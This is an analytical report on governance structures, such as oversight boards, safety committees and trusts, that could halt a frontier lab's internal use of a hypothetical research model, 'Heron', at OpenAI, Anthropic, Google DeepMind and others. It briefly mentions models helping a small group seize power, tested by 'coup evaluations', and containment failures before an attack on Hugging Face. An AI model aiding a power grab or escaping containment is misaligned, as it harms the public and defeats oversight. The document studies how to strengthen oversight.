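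In a mixed body, each group can make up for what the others lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose five to seven seats, with at least one each for AI safety research, a field with mature accountability practices (such as public health), institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No company or fund being judged gets a seat. Their body would assess companies' public accounts of who can stop a model but would not halt models itself, so it needs only one AI specialist. A board ruling on Heron would need more technical expertise. It might have three technical experts, two independent directors, an accident investigator from another industry and an employee elected by the staff.

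A board whose members come from different professions may still lack independence. If both directors owe their seats to the chief executive, the employee fears for her job and one of the experts hopes for a consulting contract, he can influence four of the seven votes. The number of members who depend on him is therefore a more useful measure of independence.

Stix and colleagues' other option is a board drawn from government agencies, for models that raise national security concerns. Officials may know about threats that companies can't see, and they have no stake in the revenue a company loses during a halt. But they answer to the government of the day. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government-run AI project, takes the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for limiting that government's influence. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them,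 and no more than three may belong to the same party. Officials would still be a poor choice if the danger were that a government and a company's leaders wanted to use Heron together.

### Why independence from the company's leaders matters most

Any chief executive has an interest in a product that sells, but a developer's leaders have an unusually large conflict of interest over internal use of a model, because they are its main beneficiaries and also decide who may use it. Faster research increases the value of their shares and their lead over rivals.

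The leaders could also misuse the model themselves. Suppose the chief executive asks the testing team for a copy of Heron that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, for a "confidential strategy project". He has it search the private messages of directors who oppose him and draft a campaign against a regulator. A customer or journalist might notice something odd about a released product, but only the people who set up this copy know about it, and they work for him. A board of employees would have to investigate its own boss, and a board of outsiders he had chosen might be slow to question him.

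The board's authority should therefore explicitly cover use by executives, and no one should be able to get an unlogged copy of a model on the chief executive's word alone. Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together. One of the two should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Stix and colleagues also call for "coup evaluations", new tests of whether a model is able and inclined to help a small group seize power. These tests were only an idea when they wrote, but the board should be able to commission them, because a chief executive who planned to seize power would be unlikely to.

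### Conditions that an outsider can check

Companies can call almost any board independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues use a stricter standard from NASA, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence. There, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. For a supervisor inside an AI developer, Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce this standard to asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". To be independent, an oversight board must meet a few more conditions, and an outsider could check all of them if the company published the board's charter and contracts.

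The first appointments are the most important. Schuett and colleagues cite Google's external AI council, which the company closed a week after announcing it in 2019, following protests over two of its members. They recommend that a special committee with the time and expertise choose the first members, and that the board then choose its own successors so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. But a board that picks its own successors may fill up with people who think alike. Requiring new members to be chosen from a list written by someone else could reduce this risk. The US National Academy of Sciences writes such a list for the nuclear safety board.

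Members also need fixed terms and strict limits on the grounds for removal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three-year terms, with removal only by a majority of the other members. Schuett and colleagues would require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and would never allow removal over the substance of a decision. Both rules leave the board to discipline itself, which could protect a popular but incompetent member. An outside arbitrator not chosen by the company could rule on misconduct instead.

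Paying board members too little is as bad as paying them too much. Axon, the Taser maker, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, or $15,000 a year with two official meetings. That is reasonable for occasional advice but not for judging Heron every week. Members who work full time need a salary, but the chief executive shouldn't set it, because the risk of losing it could influence their decisions. Shares are easier to handle because the charter can bar members from owning any in the developer or its rivals.

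The board's own budget pays for the staff and outside tests it needs to question the company's evidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage, and they favour indirect arrangements such as a trust funded several years ahead, which is how Meta funds its Oversight Board for content decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies and investors pay into a common pool, with two years' funding committed at the start and no contributor providing more than 20%. That cap requires at least five contributors, and the pool would need more than five to stay within it if one left.

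The board needs a law firm that it chooses itself and enough money set aside to go to court. If the board and the company disagree over whether a halt order covers the training jobs that Heron has launched, the company's general counsel will advise the company, and she probably reports to the chief executive. A board that had to rely on her staff would get the company's interpretation of the board's powers.

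None of these protections will last if the company can rewrite them. They are safer in a Delaware company's charter than in a board resolution, because amending the charter takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the directors. Rights attached to a special class of shares, which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on, are usually even harder to remove. The contract may also contain an override, such as a clause Schuett and colleagues mention that would let the company's directors overrule the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority that it did. This is a low barrier, because company directors often vote unanimously. If Heron's oversight board refused permission by five votes to two, a typical board of directors could overrule it in one meeting.

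### How yearly reappointment undoes the rest

Suppose Heron's developer meets all but one of these conditions. A respected committee chose the seven experts on the board. They own no shares, earn $250,000 a year each, and have a prepaid budget, their own staff and their own law firm. Only an outside arbitrator can remove them, and only for misconduct. The company can't amend the board's charter without the board's consent. But each appointment lasts one year, and the chief executive decides whether to renew it.

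In October the board votes four to three against letting Heron write the training code for its successor. In December the chief executive renews six of the seven appointments, but not that of one member who voted against the request. Because he hasn't removed her, the arbitrator has no case to hear, and he hasn't changed the charter. In January the research division submits the same request, and it passes four to three with her replacement's vote. The board still has its staff, budget and lawyers, but the chief executive has changed its majority by not renewing one appointment.

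Usually he wouldn't have to go that far, because the members know in October what will happen in December. A member who stands to lose $250,000 and the most interesting job of her career may persuade herself that the monitor is good enough after all. The minutes would record an ordinary vote, and outsiders would see a board that management had never overruled.

Longer terms help, but not enough if the chief executive still makes the appointments. With staggered three-year terms, two or three of the seven seats come up each year, so he would have chosen a majority within two years. With seven-year terms and one seat coming up each year, he would need four years. It would be better for somebody else to appoint the members, each for a single, non-renewable term. The board would lose some experience, but a member who can't be reappointed has much less reason to please anyone. She may still want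 a job at the company afterwards, and a longer term would only postpone that problem.

### Independence and expertise

Strict rules on owning shares and doing outside work would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because these people have usually helped build them.

General expertise in AI is not a good substitute. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts used in discussing catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to see the risks differently from those who didn't. She therefore warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification for judging the dangers of frontier models. But choosing board members for their familiarity with catastrophic risk probably also means choosing people who are already worried about it. Appointing authorities in nuclear safety can look for competence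 without taking sides to the same extent, because that field has a more settled body of knowledge.

She suggests recruiting members from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, from the US government's centre for AI standards, and from among people who test military technology. METR has since placed staff inside developers. Anyone who helped test Heron's monitor should not also vote on whether the tests were good enough, so the supply of qualified outsiders shrinks as companies hire or host more of them.

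One way to avoid conflicts of interest is to let experts with ties to the industry advise but not vote. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the precedent from 1945 discouraging. Four physicists advised the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb, but they were not full members, their advice was not binding, and the arrangement existed partly to appease worried scientists. She wants technical experts to have full membership and binding votes, so the board would have to manage their conflicts of interest.

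A member with a conflict of interest usually sits out the vote, so the outcome can depend on how the board counts a majority. Schuett and colleagues note that a majority can be a share of all members or only of those present. Suppose that approving Heron takes a two-thirds majority and three of the seven members sit out because they used to work with the research division. If the rule counts all seven, approval takes five votes and only four members remain. If it counts only those present, three votes are enough, so fewer than half of the members could let Heron run. Counting all members is safer, but the board would then need substitutes, or its experts' conflicts would block every request.

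Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require declared interests and a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the company. They concede that these rules would reduce the dependence and make it more visible, but not end it. Their own paper is an example, since three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. A cooling-off period also discourages candidates, who would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the world. Still, a former developer employee who has sold her shares and can't return for two years seems a better choice than a distinguished generalist with no ties, because the board can plan around a conflict it knows about but may never discover what its members failed to understand.

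### Who oversees the board

A board strong enough to restrain a chief executive could also behave badly. Its members might favour a rival or grow too friendly with the staff they see every week. They might also refuse nearly everything, because people notice accidents more than useful work that never happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a board to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

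It is hard to say whom such a board should answer to. The board has to restrain the company's managers, the shareholders mostly want returns, and the public can't see the evidence. Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of a "meta oversight board", a central organisation that would oversee the boards of several companies. It could compare decisions across companies, which no single board can do. If four boards had each restricted a model because its monitor missed 3% of attacks, and a fifth had approved a model whose monitor missed just as many, the central organisation could ask the fifth board to explain. But it would also need money, members and somebody to appoint them, so every question about a company's board would apply to it too.

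Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this chain has no end. "There is no last checker, only the next one," they write, and they rely mainly on public disclosure. The outside body in their plan would publish its funding, its decisions and its mistakes. A supervisor with the power to stop a model would also have to record its decisions not to act, and somebody else would review those decisions. This rule is particularly valuable because everyone in the company notices a halt, while a decision to leave Heron running may otherwise leave no trace. As with the duty officer's stops, the review should judge the decision rather than the outcome.

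They also want a fast right of appeal and an emergency stop that expires quickly unless the outside body extends it. Both limit the damage from a supervisor who panics or bears a grudge. But as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the stop could lapse because the outside body fails to act, so the time limit should be long enough for that body to reliably make a decision.

Another way to keep a board from becoming too powerful is to limit what it can consider. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine her proposed board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others, though she admits that the line is blurred because fear of falling behind an adversary can affect how much risk people accept. A company's board needs a slightly wider scope. If it could consider only technical safety, it could not address a chief executive's use of a perfectly obedient Heron against a regulator. Its charter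 could cover accidents and misuse, including misuse by the company's leaders, and exclude products, prices and the general direction of research.

A board should not continue once it has stopped being useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would dissolve their outside body if no company or fund had taken part after two years. That rule is sensible for a body that only publishes judgements, but not for a board with power over Heron, because the company could get rid of the board by refusing to cooperate. Instead, an outside review every three years could recommend new members or rules, with the existing board keeping its powers until its replacement was ready.

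## Existing safety committees, councils and trusts at the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic could build an oversight board from bodies they already have. OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release, and Anthropic has a trust that can replace most of the company's directors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' safety policies tend to share. The authority of these bodies is clearest over public releases and much harder to establish over a model like Heron, which only employees use.

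### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of company leaders from different departments. It oversees the company's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework deals only with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

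Before a deployment, the SAG receives a report on the model's test results and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, a second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster".

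The SAG therefore has only the power to advise, and its members are in a weak position to advise against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses whom to reappoint, the same arrangement that let Heron's chief executive change his board's majority by not renewing one member. OpenAI's chief executive would not even need a majority, because the chair, whom leadership also appoints, makes any final decision the group has to take. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. This is a modest protection, because a chief executive who ignored the group would find it hard to hide this from his staff.

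The framework applies to agents that OpenAI deploys only internally if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the SAG decides ambiguous cases. The required safeguards depend on the type of capability. A model that reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model that reaches "High" in AI research, the specific guideline requires only security controls. A model reaches that level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

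If Heron were strong at AI research but mediocre at hacking, the framework's specific guidelines would require OpenAI to secure the model against theft, but not to guard against harm the model itself might do to the company. The SAG could still ask for more, because the framework generally requires High-level models to have adequate safeguards before deployment. It also mentions a report on misalignment as a possible response when a model can act alone for long periods. But the most important safeguard for internal research would then depend on the judgement of a group that can only advise.

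At the "Critical" level, which is above High, the framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The April 2025 version specified none, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had promised two weeks earlier to revise the framework.

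### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a much stronger legal position. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the public benefit corporation running OpenAI's business. The Foundation owns only 26% of the corporation (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but it appoints and can remove all the corporation's directors. When OpenAI made the SSC independent of management in September 2024, the committee had four members, all directors: Zico Kolter, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

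The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution that same month. The committee kept that authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object to the restructuring only in exchange for commitments, some of which protect the committee's powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest public description of those powers, and it describes them twice, in different terms.

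In the first, broader description, the SSC oversees and reviews safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions in this area. In the second, more specific description, the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

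If the SSC wanted to take Heron away from OpenAI's staff, it could argue that internal use is a kind of deployment. OpenAI's own documents use the word this way. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents "deployed only internally", and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for internal and external deployment. The SSC could also argue that a model writing training code is part of development anyway, and that taking it offline is a mitigation measure.

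The corporation could respond that, under the memorandum, the most the committee can do is halt a release. An order to stop internal use might be more drastic, because it could bring the company's research to a standstill. The corporation could also argue that overseeing "processes and practices" may mean approving the rules for internal use rather than each decision. And the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so if the committee had voted only on releases until then, the contract might preserve only its vote on releases.

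The committee has the better argument, because the word "development" would mean very little if the committee could act only at release. But a committee that has to win a legal dispute before it can stop a model will often be too late. The contract may well settle this question. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general, but the public has not seen it.

Delaware's commitments leave the same gap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes oversight of development and deployment, along with an express power over releases. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. That role is much harder to describe for a model the company never launches than for one it does.

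OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, is narrower still. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Management presents material changes in the framework to the SSC "for oversight", which probably gives the committee a chance to object but no vote. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk instead. Because OpenAI has designated this policy as its framework under California law, the state would find it harder to fine the company for breaking a promise about internal models that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

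### What the committee knows and who sits near it

Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's. Under the memorandum, he may attend every meeting of the corporation's directors and their committees, and he receives the information the directors regularly get, plus anything further they get on safety and security. These information rights are good by the standards of most companies, but they only give him access to what the directors receive. If management told the directors nothing about Heron, Kolter would learn nothing about it through these rights. The SSC can also demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, and it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings on internal models.

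In September 2026 the Foundation's board gained a second technical specialist, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was previously one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He can question Kolter's technical judgement, which few of the other directors are equipped to do.

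On safety and security issues, the charter of OpenAI's corporation requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary public benefit corporation allows its directors to put safety first but doesn't require it. OpenAI's rule is hard to enforce, however, because a director who wants to protect revenue can usually find a mission-related reason for the same vote, such as getting a useful model to more people. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when so many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

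### The criticism of the committee

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, was fairly positive about the result at first. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first proposal, partly because the nonprofit had kept its approval rights over safety decisions.

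The coalition's assessment the following September was harsher. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, although it had hired people for grant-making. All SSC members work part-time. At the time, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and the two newest, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. It asked OpenAI to publish the contract, the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, and a record of when the committee has used that authority.

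Some of this is inferred from the lack of any announcement, and the SSC may have staff who haven't been made public. If it has none, it could seek them under the memorandum, which requires the corporation to provide, without charge, the people and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, so the SSC would need its fellow directors' support to get a team of engineers, but not the chief executive's permission.

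OpenAI has since moved toward the coalition's position on one point. It had committed to having a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy that commitment as Delaware worded it. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP is the nonprofit), which could be read as someone who was already on the board in October 2025, but it would be pedantic to object to a useful appointment on that basis.

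OpenAI has also stated that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Kolter has testified that management did not resist when the committee delayed releases. His testimony is reasonable evidence that the committee has some real power, but it doesn't establish that the committee could also delay a model that only staff use.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has power over who sits on the company's board, not directly over its models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the trust's rules insulate from any financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, whose only important right is to elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic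 Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to rise gradually. It is now four out of seven.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Under the trust's original terms, trustees serve for one year at a time and elect their successors. Unlike a member of Heron's board, a trustee who displeases the chief executive needs only her fellow trustees' support to keep her seat.

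Anthropic recently appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to its trust. He knows a great deal about how an independent institution resists pressure, which should help him choose directors, but he would need advice on whether Heron's monitor is good enough. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Some of the directors it has chosen, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, also look like choices for good governance rather than AI safety.

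Anthropic's stock-market listing made the trust's limits clearer. The prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

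On paper, the trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors by four to three, but if management persuades one of the four, the majority changes sides. The trustees could replace that director afterwards, but Heron would already be in use by then. The trustees also cannot act on Heron themselves. If they thought it dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors, who would have to instruct the chief executive, and that is far too slow for an emergency. The trust is better suited to protecting the people who make such decisions, since neither the founders nor the chief executive can remove a director whom the trust wants to keep.

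According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree. But founders and employees could plausibly unite against a long halt, since many employees own shares and could lose money if Anthropic lost its lead.

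### Who approves internal use at Anthropic

Management makes decisions about particular models. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "responsible scaling officer" approved relevant training and deployment decisions, received employees' reports of possible breaches, and had to notify the directors promptly of serious ones. The directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

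In October 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understands the models far better than any outside director could. But he also helps lead the research that benefits from using them, which is the kind of double role the European Code of Practice tries to avoid. He is also one of the founders whose influence the trust is supposed to balance.

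Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made regular risk reports central to it. Testing before wide internal use, such as the 24 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, does not give an independent body a vote. Even for public releases, Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Because the board's role in public releases is unclear, outsiders cannot assume that it votes on internal use.

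### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has two councils of its own executives. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles, and has been co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the February 2025 version of the company's frontier safety framework, when a model reaches an early warning threshold, one or both of these councils, or a Google-wide compliance council, must approve the response plan.

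In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the framework to some internal use. It already reviewed "safety cases" (written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable) before external launches, and it now also reviews them before large-scale internal deployment of models that have reached a dangerous level of ability in AI research. This suits Heron better than anything in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because the ability that makes Heron valuable triggers a review before staff use the model widely.

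The term "large-scale" is a weakness, and OpenAI's framework uses it too. Heron's first users were 40 engineers, which a company could honestly call a small trial. But 40 engineers can run thousands of copies of a model, and a single copy with permission to edit its successor's training code could do more damage than a thousand that summarise meetings. A better rule would depend on the number of copies and their permissions. The other weakness is that executives sit on the councils, so the review is not independent of the company's leaders.

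Meta and xAI leave these decisions to managers. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership group decides what to do after reviewers have assessed a model. Meta limits access to a core research team if the model is high-risk, and stops development if the risk is critical. These rules cover models inside the company, but Zuckerberg ultimately controls the people who apply them. xAI's framework of August 2025 makes individual employees "risk owners" for particular dangers, and the company may shut down a system in an emergency. Both companies will have to create something new to comply with the White House Accord.

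### The bodies side by side

| Body | Members and who appoints them | What it is told | What it can order | Who can overrule it | Does its remit cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Company leaders; OpenAI's leadership appoints them each year | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Nothing; it recommends | The chief executive | Yes, for significant new agents |
| OpenAI's SSC | Directors of the Foundation; the Foundation's board appoints them | Reports on request; the chair sees what the corporation's directors see | Safety measures, including halting a release | Probably the Foundation's board | Probably, as "development and deployment"; the contract is not published |
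| Anthropic's LTBT | Five trustees, who elect their successors | Notice of major corporate changes, under the original terms | The replacement of four of seven directors | The founders and employees together | Only indirectly, through the directors |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | One senior employee | Assessments of capabilities and safeguards; staff reports | Approval or refusal of training and deployment decisions | The board of directors | Training, certainly; internal use, if it counts as a relevant deployment |
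| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Executives; full membership not published | Response plans and safety cases | Approval or refusal of these | Not published | Yes, for large-scale use of models that are strong at AI research |

The bodies closest to decisions about the models are the least independent. Google DeepMind's councils and Anthropic's scaling officer can turn down a request, but they are part of management. The trust is the most independent of the five but the furthest from any decision about Heron. The SSC comes closest to combining independence with authority. Its main defects are that its power over internal use is unclear and it has too little time.

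### Three ways to add the missing power

A developer could widen the remit of a body it already has, create a subgroup under that body, or found a new one.

OpenAI could widen its committee's remit most quickly. The Foundation's board could pass a resolution requiring the SSC's approval before any model above the High level enters internal use, and allowing the SSC to halt any internal model at any time. The nonprofit and the corporation would then amend their contract to match. They would have to notify California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require his consent to a change in the SSC's authority. The SSC would keep its existing advantages, including the ban on considering profits and the right to resources.

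The workload would also be far too large. If OpenAI brought the SSC 20 requests like Heron's each month, and each took six hours to read, a member would spend 120 hours a month, or three full working weeks, on reading alone. Part-time directors would soon be approving files they had not read. They could start doing the same with public releases, which they now have time to consider properly.

The SSC could solve the problem of time by setting up a panel of full-time experts to rule on internal use, keeping the difficult appeals for itself. Under Delaware law, only directors can sit on a committee that exercises a board's powers, so a panel of outsiders could not be a true subcommittee. But the SSC can require mitigation measures, so it could order the corporation not to begin any significant internal use until the panel agrees. An executive who ignored the panel would then be disobeying the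 SSC. The order would be open to the same legal challenge as a direct halt, so the Foundation should first make the committee's power over internal use explicit.

The panel would share the SSC's weaknesses. Anyone able to narrow the SSC's authority could also abolish the panel, and busy directors might approve whatever the experts recommended. Requiring the SSC to review a few randomly chosen panel approvals each month would help with the second problem.

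At Anthropic, a committee of the four directors the trust appoints, rather than the trust itself, should rule on Heron. If the trustees ruled, they would need a technical staff and, having made the operational decisions, could no longer judge impartially whether the directors were handling safety well. Four votes out of seven should be enough to create the committee, unless the charter requires more, and it could serve as the independent committee that the Accord calls for. It could then have an expert panel like OpenAI's. The founders could not dismiss the committee's members, and this protection would be the trust's most useful contribution.

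A new body makes most sense where all the existing ones are made up of managers, as at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind could easily give its councils more authority over internal use, and their members know the models well, but executives would still be judging their own plans. A new body could have outside members, long single terms and its own budget from the start. It would take the longest to set up, and at companies with a controlling shareholder it would last only as long as the shareholder tolerated it, unless the shareholder gave up some rights by contract.

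OpenAI has less reason to create a new body, because it already has several with overlapping duties. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed, wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and a Mission Advisory Council together, as bodies that all hold responsibility for overseeing safety. They may just have wanted as many readers as possible, but another body would make it even easier for each to assume that one of the others was dealing with Heron.

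### Who has the last word

Suppose Heron belonged to OpenAI. The SAG advises against letting it write training code, but the chief executive approves the request anyway. The *Preparedness Framework* allows this because it gives him "all final decisions". The SSC then orders him to stop, citing the memorandum. He replies that the memorandum covers only releases and that Heron is not intended for release.

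The framework allows "the Board" to reverse a decision, which could settle a dispute between the chief executive and the SSC, but it is unclear which board this means. OpenAI wrote that version before the restructuring, and the company now has two boards. If it means the corporation's board, the people who run the business would be judging between their own chief executive and the committee that is supposed to oversee them. If it means the Foundation's board, the result may be much the same, because nearly all its members also sit on the corporation's board. The Foundation's board could support the SSC and threaten to dismiss the corporation's directors, but most of those directors are its own members. It could also end the dispute by narrowing the SSC's authority, provided it gave the attorney general advance notice.

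California's attorney general could argue that the approval right covers internal use in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum. The SSC is not a party to the memorandum, so it would depend on him to bring the case. Even if he did, Heron could finish its successor's training code before the first hearing.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer approve Heron, the directors can overrule them, the trustees can replace a majority of the directors, and the founders can overrule the trustees if the employees agree. Because the chief executive is also a founder, he could have both the first say and, with enough support, the final say. He would have to win that support openly among staff who include many safety researchers, which might deter him from trying. Even so, the structure protects Anthropic's mission much better against an outsider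 who wants to abandon it than against founders who sincerely believe that Heron serves it.

Either company could avoid most of this with two rules. The first would keep a refusal in force while anyone disputes it, so that those who want to use the model could not gain from delay. The second would allow only directors with no role in the business to overturn a refusal, by a recorded vote with reasons. At OpenAI, only Kolter and Christiano appear to qualify, and Kolter would be reviewing his own committee's decision. The Foundation would have to appoint several more directors who sit only on its board before such a vote could be a serious check.

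## How safety bodies at AI companies have acted under commercial pressure

A rule that keeps a refusal in force during a dispute is useful only if people obey it when doing so costs them money. AI companies have had safety bodies since at least 2019, and six episodes give some idea of how these bodies act under commercial pressure. For each, the important facts are the body's formal powers, what it knew, what it decided, who prevailed, and whether the case involved models used inside the company. For the 2026 cases, it also matters who made the decision, because a chief executive's choice to stop a model doesn't show whether a board could have forced him to stop it.

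### Google's advisory council

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The council could only advise, and it would have known only what Google brought to its meetings.

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council little more than a week after announcing it, before the council had held a meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others had objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and another member had withdrawn.

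The pressure on Google came from its staff and the press, not from lost revenue, and the council had not yet given any advice that the company could have disliked. The case therefore shows little about how a company treats unwelcome safety advice. It better shows how easily a company can dissolve a body that it created by announcement alone. Google needed nobody's consent, and the members had no contract or charter to defend.

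### The joint board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger body, the joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in October 2023 that either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved the tests later.

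Microsoft was preparing to challenge Google in search, so it had good reason to hurry. It is unknown whether anyone deliberately avoided the vote. Engineers run small experiments on search engines all the time, and somebody may not have realised that this one needed permission. Either way, the board knew nothing in advance, and Microsoft could run the experiment without a vote because it had a working copy of the model.

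The test reached members of the public, so it was not internal use, but it was small and unannounced, as internal experiments usually are. A developer could start using Heron the same way, with a few engineers trying it on real work before anyone thinks to ask the board. It would help if Heron could run outside the test environment only with a digital key that the board's own staff issue after a vote. Approval after the fact sets a bad precedent because it teaches employees that they can put off asking.

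### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more power than either of these bodies. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote on the board's members. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, later said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup investment fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes one example, in which Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the documents and found approval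 for only one. The independent directors learned of the test in India from an employee who stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting, during which management had not mentioned it.

Much of the directors' evidence against Altman came from two senior executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Sutskever, who was also a director, voted for the dismissal. Within three days both had signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

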